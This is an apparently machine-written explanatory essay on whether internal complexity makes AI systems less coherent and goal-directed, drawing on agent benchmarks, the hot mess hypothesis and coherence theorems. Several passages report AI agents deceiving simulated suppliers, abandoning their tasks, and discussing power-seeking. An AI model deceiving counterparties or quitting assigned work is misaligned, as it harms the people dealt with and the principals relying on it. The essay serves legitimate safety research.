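# Does greater internal complexity make learned systems less coherent and goal-directed?

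## What it means for a learned system to be complex, coherent and goal-directed

In research on artificial intelligence, coherence is the degree to which a system's actions serve a common purpose and do not undo one another. Researchers ask how coherence changes as systems grow mainly about large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which learn from large amounts of text. Companies now run them as agents, programs that carry out a job by taking many actions in sequence.

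Greater internal complexity could plausibly make a learned system either less coherent or more coherent. A larger network contains more that could pull its behaviour in different directions, but developers also reward networks for finishing long tasks, which require consistent behaviour. The answer matters because many people fear that an advanced AI pursuing a goal its makers never intended would gather power to achieve it, and a system that cannot stick to a goal seems unlikely to do this. Researchers disagree about these questions partly because they use "coherence" for several different properties.

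### A shop run for a year

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much money an AI agent can make by running a simulated online shop for a year. The simulation is built from the records of 98,843 real products on a Chinese wholesale site. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for fifty listings. It can act every twelve simulated hours and is scored only on the shop's net assets at the end. Refunds and bad reviews arrive some time after the decisions that caused them, so the agent has to keep revisiting old choices.

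Three people with no e-commerce experience ran the same shop, and their conduct is a fair example of unified behaviour. They acted at every opportunity. As their cash grew, they moved into more expensive products, and when some of those did poorly, they went back to cheap products that sold quickly. They finished with an average of 217,610 yuan, while the best of sixteen combinations of a language model and an agent framework (the software that supplies a model's tools and memory) averaged 59,460 yuan.

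Disunited behaviour took several forms. In one run, an agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 concluded on Day 104 that the shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act, though useful moves were still available. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which uses a simulated vending-machine business, reports an older and more extreme case. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked stock and daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, the same model mistook undelivered orders for delivered ones, declared the business closed and, when it was still charged the $2 daily fee, tried to contact the FBI.

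That model is long out of date. On the successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ends the simulated year with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an outside description of the test.

A poor financial result cannot by itself show whether an agent pursued its goal incoherently or was mistaken about a fact. On Day 282 of one *MerchantBench* run, an agent built on Qwen3.7-Max mistook Day 285 for the last day of the year and stopped filling empty slots, although 83 days remained. Letting stock run down is sensible three days before closing, so the agent's behavior was consistent with its goal, given its mistake about the date.

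### Why a fixed training objective need not produce a fixed goal

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model predicts which word or fragment of a word comes next in a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true continuation slightly more probable. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or a person scores the attempts. The algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable.

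A trained model need not have the scoring rule as its goal. The rule is part of the training software, while the developer ships only the parameters, and training preserves whatever internal habits earned high scores. Suppose every practice shop made more money with a full shelf. An agent that aims at profit and an agent that aims at full shelves would then score alike, and training could produce either. They would behave differently only in a shop where some slots are better left empty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) discusses this danger, usually called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries an unintended goal into situations that training did not cover. Training could also produce an agent with no overall goal, only separate routines for restocking, pricing and complaints that happened to make a profit in the practice shops.

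Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from this last possibility. Before reinforcement learning, they write, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system, such as the weather, is anything whose next state follows from its present state by some rule. An optimiser steers towards high values of some quantity. On their account, developers have to train a model both to optimise and to optimise the right quantity, and nobody knows which of the two will prove more robust. They assume this contrast between dynamical systems and optimisers and do not test it. A critic could reply that a network which learns to predict the writing of purposeful people has already learned a good deal about pursuing purposes.

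### Complexity and its stand-ins

Representational complexity is the number of distinct features, concepts and behavioural tendencies that a network encodes, together with how intricately they interact. Researchers rarely measure it directly. Instead they use proxies that should rise with it, but each of the usual proxies omits some part of it.

Parameter count is the most common measure of complexity. Hägele and colleagues compare models of the Qwen3 family, which share one architecture and run up to 32 billion parameters, but call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". Size is no better as a proxy for complexity, because it only limits how much a network can hold, and how much of that capacity the network uses depends on training. A very large network trained only on multiplication tables might be quite simple inside.

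Scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) have the opposite fault, because they can change when the network stays the same. Shi and colleagues ran each model in a bare framework called ReAct and in a fuller one, Hermes, which adds planning, memory and code execution. Qwen3.7-Max's score rose from 20,660 yuan with ReAct to 59,460 with Hermes, although its parameters did not change.

Breadth of behaviour is closer to the idea of "many tendencies". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as one of four dimensions of agency and profiles systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a driverless car. But breadth doesn't measure how the tendencies interact. Measured by breadth, AlphaGo is simple because it only plays Go, even if its evaluation of a board is intricate.

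Hägele and colleagues sort questions by difficulty using the length of a model's reasoning, the text it generates for its own use before it answers. Accuracy does fall as reasoning lengthens. But the same network reasons briefly about an easy question and at length about a hard one, so a finding about long reasoning is a finding about demanding tasks. Applying it to complex networks requires a further assumption.

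### Four meanings of coherence

*Cross-run consistency* means that a model does the same thing each time it repeats a task. (A run is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or action.) Hägele and colleagues measure one form of it by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every run, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. Suppose the right price for a kettle is 100 yuan. One agent charges 120 in every run, and another charges 80 in half its runs and 120 in the rest. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. Because it is a ratio, error-incoherence can rise while a model's total error falls.

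*Within-run persistence* means that a model keeps working toward one end throughout a single run. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Hermes framework showed little persistence, although its results were consistent across runs. Its final assets varied by only 10 per cent (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across three runs, the least of any model in that framework, though three runs are few. Yet its activity reliably tailed off, and in its least active thirty days it used, on average, just 31.7 per cent of its chances to act.

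Activity is a crude measure of persistence. Shi and colleagues also ran a simple script that checked the shop daily and refilled its shelves by rule. It scored 100 per cent for activity but ended the year with less money than Opus.

*Preference coherence* means that one stable ranking, or one utility function, can describe a model's choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a merchant will pay a small fee to swap kettles for fans, another to swap fans for umbrellas, and a third to swap umbrellas for kettles. No ranking fits those choices, and the merchant could keep trading in a circle until the money runs out. Preference coherence differs from consistency across runs, because an agent might make the same circular trades every time. It also differs from persistence at a task, because an agent might give a coherent ranking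 of products whenever asked and still stop running the shop partway through the year.

*Internal unity* means that the parts of a system work together instead of against one another, and it is hard to judge from outward behaviour. A heater and an air conditioner running at the same time can hold a room at 20 degrees all day, even though they work against each other. Conversely, a network with a single well-integrated planner could behave inconsistently across attempts. If the planner chose the first product it sells at random, it could run a toy shop on one attempt and a luggage shop on the next, with full persistence both times.

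### Complicated goals

An agent can have a complicated goal without any of these failures. The owner of the shop may care about profit, the star rating, fines, the treatment of suppliers and a thousand other things. A utility function with a thousand terms still gives each outcome a single number, and an agent that maximised it would trade the terms off against one another consistently.

Such an agent might seem erratic to an onlooker, turning down a profitable product one day and cutting a price the next. Behavior can change even when the goal is simple. The human merchants in *MerchantBench* had the same objective all year, but they paid suppliers an average of 43 to 53 yuan per item in the first three months and 59 to 91 yuan in the last three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore treat goal complexity as a separate dimension from autonomy, efficacy and generality.

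The opposite problem also arises, because a utility function with enough freedom will fit any behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that every deterministic policy (a rule that fixes one action for each situation) is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, since a utility function can assign a high value to whatever the system does. By that standard, the vending agent's emails to the FBI would count as perfect pursuit of a goal. They avoid the problem by scoring outcomes in the world and leaving out the system's actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. That penalty would be a problem here because it would make a complicated goal look like a weak one.

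### Measuring goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that the pursuit of an outcome explains its behaviour and that its behaviour adapts when the route to the outcome changes. For example, a goal-directed merchant whose supplier drops a product looks for a replacement instead of sending the old order out of habit.

MacDermott and colleagues quantify the explanatory half of this definition. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The candidate utility function gives +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. They imagine one mouse for every possible success rate, each behaving as randomly as its rate allows. They then find the imaginary mouse that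 best predicts the real one and compare that prediction with a coin toss.

If a mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a coin toss the figure is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the position of the cheese predicts the movements of both equally well.

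Systems that pursue easy goals score low on this measure. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best possible policy's score fell, because hitting a large target is weak evidence that the policy was aiming for it. A more serious limit is that the score can miss adaptation, which is half of the definition. It describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was computed, so the profit-seeker and the shelf-filler can get the same score until the market changes.

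Ability muddies the picture further. An agent that earns little because it cannot do the sums ends the year looking much like one that stopped trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how far a model uses the capabilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its capabilities allow − random score)

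One study estimated the best score each model could attain by testing each part of a job separately. The jobs involved building towers from blocks of unknown height, and most models of spring 2025 fell short of their best attainable score. Models typically measured the blocks carefully when measuring was the whole job, but less thoroughly when it was one step in a larger job. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also objects to judging goal-directedness by results alone. It supplements behavioural tests with probes, tools that try to read an agent's plans and its picture of its surroundings from the network's internal activity.

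### The chain of claims

According to one argument, growing complexity makes advanced AI less dangerous in at least one respect. More capable models encode more features and tendencies, and under the hot mess hypothesis, the more a system encodes, the harder it is for it to hold to one goal. A system without a steady goal is less likely to seek power, meaning to act to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes.

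The conclusion is a reply to an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Whether a merchant wants to make a profit, earn good reviews or get kettles to as many people as possible, it helps to have money and stay in business. Everitt and colleagues note that many accounts of AI risk, including power-seeking, rely on such shared means, and they call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means toward a long-term end. Hägele and colleagues accordingly expect the failures of very capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

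Any step in this chain could fail to hold. Capability can rise through better tools with no added complexity, as it did for Qwen3.7-Max. Complexity might reduce one kind of coherence without affecting the others. Whether incoherence makes a system safer depends heavily on which kind of coherence it lacks. Poor cross-run consistency offers little protection, because an agent that pursues profit in one run and good reviews in the next can use money in both. Poor persistence should offer more, because an agent that gives up on Day 104 stops accumulating resources.

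An ordinary goal can also lead a system to use unwelcome means. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs gave each of three new models $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 showed them made-up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra, while Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor despite its deception. Cheating a simulated supplier is very different from seeking power, but the models did it when their only assigned goal was to make money.

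## Theory: why complexity might make unified behaviour harder

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who later worked with Hägele and colleagues on their experiments, proposed the hot mess hypothesis in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was partly generalising from people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet but still pursue inconsistent goals and undermine their own efforts. He supported the hypothesis with a small survey of scientists and an argument that does not depend on the survey.

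The argument is that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is "an extremely strong constraint", because the goal has to govern everything the system does. More intelligent systems are also more complex, and complex systems are harder to control, so the constraint should become harder to satisfy as intelligence grows.

"Control" can mean engineers' ability to direct a machine or the machine's ability to direct its own behaviour towards a goal. If engineers find a complicated machine hard to control, it doesn't follow that the machine can't hold to a goal. A determined burglar, for example, is hard for others to control but pursues a goal consistently. To support the hypothesis, complexity has to interfere with the system's own pursuit of a goal as well as with its owner's attempts to direct it.

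"Coherence" is also a broad term. Sohl-Dickstein asks how well a single fixed utility function explains what an entity does, which is close to preference coherence, and how far the entity undermines itself, which is closer to internal unity. In a footnote, he restates the hypothesis as a prediction about consistency across runs: variance will outweigh bias in the behaviour of very capable AI.

One contributor to the Alignment Forum's discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that abler agents might look more disordered because they have more options, and choosing well among them is harder. The gap between an agent's best performance and its usual performance therefore widens. For example, a thermostat that heats a room with the window open can't do any better, but a person who does the same could have shut the window. On this account, the person may be far more goal-directed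 than the thermostat and still waste more of what they could achieve.

Sohl-Dickstein allows for something similar. He treats an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability and a coherent fraction of 0.9 has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units and a fraction of 0.3 has 30. More intelligent systems could therefore get better at reaching their goals even if the hypothesis is true.

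### Optimisers among all possible dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues make the argument more mathematical by treating a language model's successive states as a path through a space with very many dimensions, one for each number needed to describe the state. Most rules for moving through such a space do not lead steadily towards anything. They write that systems that optimise a fixed loss (a score in which lower is better) are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". They offer this as a reason to expect incoherence, but did not test whether it is the cause.

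A set has measure zero if a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. Such a set can still be infinite. For example, a line contains infinitely many points, but a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it because the line has no thickness.

A shop with two quantities to get right is enough to show how this applies to optimisers. Let x be the gap between its price and the best price, and y the gap between its stock and the best stock. Suppose the gaps change at these rates:

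rate of change of x = p·x + q·y

rate of change of y = r·x + u·y

The shop follows the steepest path down some fixed loss only if q equals r. This is because each rate must be minus the slope of the loss in its own direction, and the two cross-effects of a smooth loss are always equal. If someone picks the four numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability that q equals r is zero.

But that result depends almost entirely on the word "exactly". A weaker condition is that the shop's distance from its best price and stock shrinks at every moment, wherever it starts. If the four numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, about 15 per cent of shops meet this condition. With one quantity instead of two, half of all shops meet it, and with three only about 2.5 per cent do. So systems that make steady progress are not vanishingly rare in small spaces, but they quickly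 become rarer as dimensions are added.

This gives some support to the other half of the argument, in which Hägele and colleagues say that as a model gains broader capabilities, its effective space of states and actions expands and the model becomes harder to constrain. In a blog post about the paper, they also say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the dimension of that space. They do not derive this, but such growth could occur because each added dimension multiplies the number of possible combinations. If each dimension is divided into ten bands, two dimensions give 100 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰. If the system needed a separate instruction for each combination, no feasible amount of training would be enough.

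However, a system does not always need separate instructions for each situation. A sorting program of a few lines can handle all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items, and the short rule "move downhill" works in any number of dimensions. The number of situations a system faces is therefore a poor guide to how hard good behaviour is to learn. It matters more whether a short rule covers them and whether training finds that rule.

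### The reply that everything useful is rare

The critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a different objection to the measure-zero argument, in a rebuttal written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Its point is that systems that produce grammatical English are also measure zero, as are systems that can do arithmetic. If rarity were a reason not to expect a property, nobody should expect language models to write sentences. The measure-zero argument wrongly treats networks as if developers picked them at random, when training is a directed search for networks that do useful things.

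Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the point about grammar and arithmetic and said it was his point too. He argued that almost every interesting property is measure zero, so developers have to work hard to get any of them, including acting as an optimiser. He added that companies work to reduce a model's total error but don't really try to control how that error divides into bias and variance.

That reply saves the claim by reducing it to a much weaker one, that goal pursuit takes effort. The critical essay had already conceded that this might be trivially true, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are making that effort. The argument doesn't show that coherent goal pursuit is harder to train than grammar, which models learned long ago. Measure zero can't be used to rank their difficulty, because all sets of measure zero have the same measure.

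The rarity argument still gives some reason to doubt that a model will develop one overarching goal without training that favours it. A developer who rewards a model for running a shop well, and then for fixing a bug, trains it to pursue each goal competently in turn. The model can get full marks on both tasks without having any goal common to both. The argument gives much less reason to doubt that a model will pursue the goal of the task it is given.

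### Training without a fixed objective

Even training meant to make a system pursue a goal may not push it toward a single one. Sohl-Dickstein notes that reinforcement learning usually has no well-defined, unchanging objective, because the algorithm often learns from data that earlier versions of the model produced and often trains several models that affect one another. In the common actor-critic arrangement, for example, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Training shifts the actor toward actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's estimates then have to be updated because the actor behaves differently.

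He compares the process to a non-conservative dynamical system. In a conservative system, movement always goes down the slope of some fixed landscape, so a path can never return to where it started. In a non-conservative system, it can. For example, the two-quantity shop moves in circles if q is 1, r is −1 and the other two numbers are zero.

Nota (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that a similar problem affects a widely used family of algorithms. Policy gradient methods are supposed to adjust a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward, with later rewards discounted (counted for less). Many versions leave out one of the discount factors that the theory requires, and Nota showed that the resulting update need not follow the slope of any function. In one constructed example, the updates push the model towards the behaviour that earns the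 least reward, with or without discounting, even when there is no sampling error.

A constructed example proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does in practice. A training process without a fixed objective can also produce a system that pursues goals. Sohl-Dickstein's own example of such a process is evolution. Sexual selection can give a species oversized claws or tails that help individual males compete but make the species as a whole less fit. Yet a peacock looks for food, avoids foxes and courts peahens quite purposefully. The lack of a single training objective makes it harder to say which goals a system will end up with, but it is weaker evidence that the system will have none.

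### How errors build up over a long task

Hägele and colleagues also argue that variance typically accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something actively corrects it. Small random differences early on could therefore make two runs of the same task diverge widely, reducing cross-run consistency. Within-run persistence may also decline if the accumulated differences lead a model away from its original purpose.

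A shop's stock record makes a simple model. Let x(t) be the gap between the number of kettles in the record and the number on the shelf after t days. The gap starts at zero, and each day's entries add a random error that averages zero and has variance s²:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

The number a is the share of today's gap that survives until tomorrow. If the daily errors are independent, the variance V of the gap across many identical shops follows from the one before:

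V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + s²

If nobody counts the shelf, a is 1 and each day adds another s², so after 100 days the variance is 100s². If someone corrects a tenth of the gap every day, a is 0.9 and a² is 0.81. The variance then stops growing when V = 0.81V + s², which gives V = s²/0.19, or about 5.3s². If the daily error has a standard deviation of about 2 kettles, the uncounted record is typically out by 20 kettles after 100 days, while the corrected one is out by between 4 and 5, even after 10,000 days.

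| Share of the gap that survives each step (a) | Variance after 10 steps | Variance after 100 steps | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6s² | 5.3s² | 5.3s² |
| 0.99 | 9.2s² | 44s² | 50s² |
| 1 | 10s² | 100s² | grows without limit |
| 1.05 | 16s² | about 169,000s² | grows without limit |

In the last row, errors cause further errors, as might happen when an agent misreads a delivery notice and bases its later decisions on the mistake. How far a system drifts therefore depends on error correction, not just on the length of the task. A system can work indefinitely without drifting far if a is below 1, but can be far off course within a hundred steps if a is above 1. Short tests don't distinguish systems well, since the variances for a = 0.99 and a = 1 are almost the same after 10 steps.

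Hägele and colleagues doubt that correction will be easy for agents in the real world. Ensembling reduces variance by combining several attempts, but an agent that has shipped an order can't undo the shipment and try again. An agent can still correct some mistakes without undoing them. A merchant who orders too many kettles can cut the price, and the human merchants in *MerchantBench* made up for poor purchases by returning to cheaper products.

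*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to a goal within a single conversation. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while successive requests pushed them to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in shopping and airline dialogues. At each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for a model that keeps to the goal.

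The difference levelled off instead of growing. Dongre and colleagues also fitted a line relating the change in divergence at each turn to the current divergence. In the stock record's terms, the slope is a − 1, so pure accumulation would give 0 and the slow correction above would give −0.1. Without reminders of the goal, the slopes ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. They interpret the negative slopes as a sign of a restoring force.

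Independent noise around a fixed level would also produce a slope near −1, even if nothing pulled the model back. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and in a series that short, even deviations that purely accumulate tend to produce a negative slope. With reminders, one small model's slope was −2.44, which taken literally means that each deviation is followed by a larger one in the opposite direction. A model can also stabilise at the wrong level. The estimated resting level was about 20 for Llama 3.1 8B and under 2 for GPT-4.1. The results are evidence against runaway drift in brief conversations with models that are now old, but they cannot establish what happens over the hundreds of decisions in a simulated year.

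The stock record also shows how error-incoherence can fall over time. Suppose nobody counts the shelf, and the clerk's daily errors are still about 2 kettles in size but now average a fifth of a kettle too high. After 10 days, this bias has added 2 kettles to the record, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 40 and error-incoherence is 0.91. After 100 days, the squared bias and the variance are both 400, and error-incoherence is 0.5. After 1,000 days, the squared bias is 40,000, the variance is 4,000 and error-incoherence is 0.09.

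The variance grew throughout, but a consistent bias adds up faster than random errors, which partly cancel. If a model's steps share even a slight bias and nothing corrects it, its failures on the longest tasks could be its most systematic ones. The accumulation of errors therefore does not by itself imply that failures on long tasks will be mostly random. The rise in error-incoherence with task length that the 2026 experiments measured must have some further cause.

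### Skills that never learned to work together

Another argument is that adding parts to a system can make it less unified. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gave the example of Google, which can do far more today than when it had fewer than ten employees but is probably less coherent. Different parts of a large company duplicate work, work against one another and miss chances to help each other. The same commenter described a student who memorises new theorems from a textbook. The student can now solve more problems, but their knowledge is less integrated because they can't prove the theorems, relate them to other mathematics or recognise where else they would be useful.

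As a system grows, the number of possible conflicts between its parts increases much faster than the number of parts. Ten employees form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. A language model learns an enormous number of separate skills and tendencies from text by different people with different purposes, and researchers find that features inside networks often share neurons. A model running a shop might have both a habit of soothing customers with refunds and a habit of protecting margins, each sensible in the context where the model learned it.

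A system can have many isolated skills without its parts working against one another. The student's theorems, for example, are poorly connected but do not damage anything the student already knew. The commenter also separates relative coherence, how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from absolute coherence, the ability to put many things together at all. A company of thousands may waste half its effort and still build things that ten perfectly coordinated people could not. The argument from many parts supports the claim that relative coherence falls, but it has little bearing on absolute coherence.

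The pairs also don't all have to be coordinated one by one. Companies have managers, budgets and shared rules, and Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that such structures may let an organisation pursue a goal more coherently than its members could alone. Training does something comparable for a network, because it adjusts all the parameters involved in a task to improve a single score. If the refund habit and the margin habit are both active in a practice shop and their combination loses money, training will weaken one or teach the network when to use each. If they are never active together in training, nothing reconciles them, and they may first conflict in a real shop.

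## Theory: why capability might make behaviour more unified

The arguments on the other side start from the money, time or effort that an agent wastes when its choices conflict. A more capable agent should be better at finding and removing this waste. If it doesn't remove it, the people who train it have reasons to.

### The money pump

The merchant whose preferences run in a circle prefers product A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 yuan to swap for the preferred product. The merchant starts with one unit of C and 100 yuan. A trader offers B in exchange for C and 1 yuan, then A in exchange for B and 1 yuan, then C in exchange for A and 1 yuan. The merchant accepts every offer and now has C again and 97 yuan. After 33 such rounds, the merchant has C and 1 yuan.

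Philosophers call this a money pump. The merchant followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, refusing to trade, would have been better in some respect the merchant cares about and worse in none. No utility function can represent circular preferences like these.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a similar cycle of pizza toppings to introduce the general claim that we can view an agent as having consistent utilities if it isn't throwing away things it wants. Consistency doesn't determine what the agent wants. Three products can be ranked in six ways without ties, and any of these rankings would stop the pump.

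Inconsistent choices can waste resources even when no trader exploits them. Yudkowsky also describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left by buying the machine instead. To avoid such mistakes, he has to spend as if a life had one consistent price, even if he would be horrified to name it.

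### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The standard theorem about utility comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
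- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u describes its preferences in the following way. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

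expected utility = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The axioms also let us work out the utilities. Suppose the worst year leaves a shop with nothing and the best leaves it with 100,000 yuan. We give these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1, then find the gamble between them that the merchant considers exactly as good as a certain 50,000 yuan. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, 50,000 yuan has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace 50,000 yuan with that gamble wherever it appears, so a coin toss between 50,000 yuan and nothing has a utility of 0.35. The merchant should therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of 100,000 yuan, which has a utility of 0.4.

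People often violate independence. In Yudkowsky's version of an experiment named after the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

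The second pair of gambles is the first pair, played only if a coin lands tails. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin landed tails, another penny to switch back. Whichever way it landed, they would have been better off not switching. Yudkowsky presents such cases as intuitive arguments and says that mathematicians wouldn't consider them proofs.

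### Whether incoherent agents must be exploitable

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects that no theorem supports the central claim that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will, in at least some situation, follow a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does, but it only covers agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

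Thornley mainly challenges completeness. A merchant might have no preference between a year that ends with 50,000 yuan and a 4.2-star rating and one that ends with 40,000 yuan and 4.8 stars. If the merchant were indifferent, adding 100 yuan to either option would make the merchant prefer it. If the addition doesn't do this, the merchant has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent.

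A trader might try to exploit the gap by using a third option, A−, which is A with 100 yuan less. The merchant is willing to swap A for B and then B for A−, but after both swaps has lost 100 yuan. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a merchant who has given up A refuses A− and keeps B. He shows that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

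The rule makes the merchant's choices depend on the past, since a merchant who had never held A could accept A−. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book of money-pump arguments, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. This is a claim about what rationality requires, and Thornley replies that an advanced AI might follow the rule anyway. The dispute matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness.

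One commenter on Thornley's essay thought completeness was quite reasonable and challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it. Another possibility raised in the discussion was a very powerful AI that breaks the axioms only in some tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would strictly represent that AI, but this would hardly reassure anyone worried about it. Thornley's objection therefore refutes the claim of mathematical certainty but leaves open how close to coherent a capable AI would be in practice.

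The philosopher Adam Bales has examined whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation in the first place. The merchant with circular preferences loses nothing if nobody offers all three swaps. A merchant who remembers earlier trades could also stop after one round, having lost only 3 yuan, without deciding which product is best. The pressure to fix an inconsistency therefore depends on how large the resulting losses are.

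Fixing incoherence can also take a lot of computation, and Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much. He adds that if a powerful AI can't find a flaw in its own choices, people won't see the flaw either, so the AI will look coherent to them. This is plausible for a system that checks its choices better than people could, but it doesn't apply to the shop agent that gave up on Day 104, because anyone reading the log could see its mistake.

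### Committees that sign contracts

An agent might have incomplete preferences because it is made of several parts with different preferences. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once argued that if each of these subagents has its own utility function and can veto any trade, the group can avoid exploitation even if no single utility function describes it. His model was a financial market, which is very hard to exploit even though its traders want different things.

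Thornley pointed out a weakness in this arrangement. Suppose the committee holds A and could trade it for B, then trade B for A+, a slightly better version of A. A committee that only accepts trades it strictly prefers will turn down B and never get A+.

Wentworth himself withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a co-author. In its main example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another, which both must agree to. The utilities below come from the essay, but the shares are invented for illustration.

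| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | How often they end with it | How often with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 40% | 50% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers start, they could agree that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the probabilities chosen so that they eat anchovy as often as they would have without the agreement. Overall, they would then eat pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. With these shares, David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2.

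Whenever the group has gaps of this kind, its members can gain from another contract. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that the members have an incentive to keep making contracts until the group acts like a single utility maximiser.

They acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The argument also doesn't directly refute Thornley's rule, because his guarantee applies to agents who know which trades are coming, whereas the pizza offers are random.

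The tendencies inside a neural network can't negotiate a contract themselves, but *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a designer, evolution or training could make one for them. However, training can only settle conflicts that arise in practice, so it may never produce a contract between the shop agent's refund and margin habits.

### Coherence without a goal

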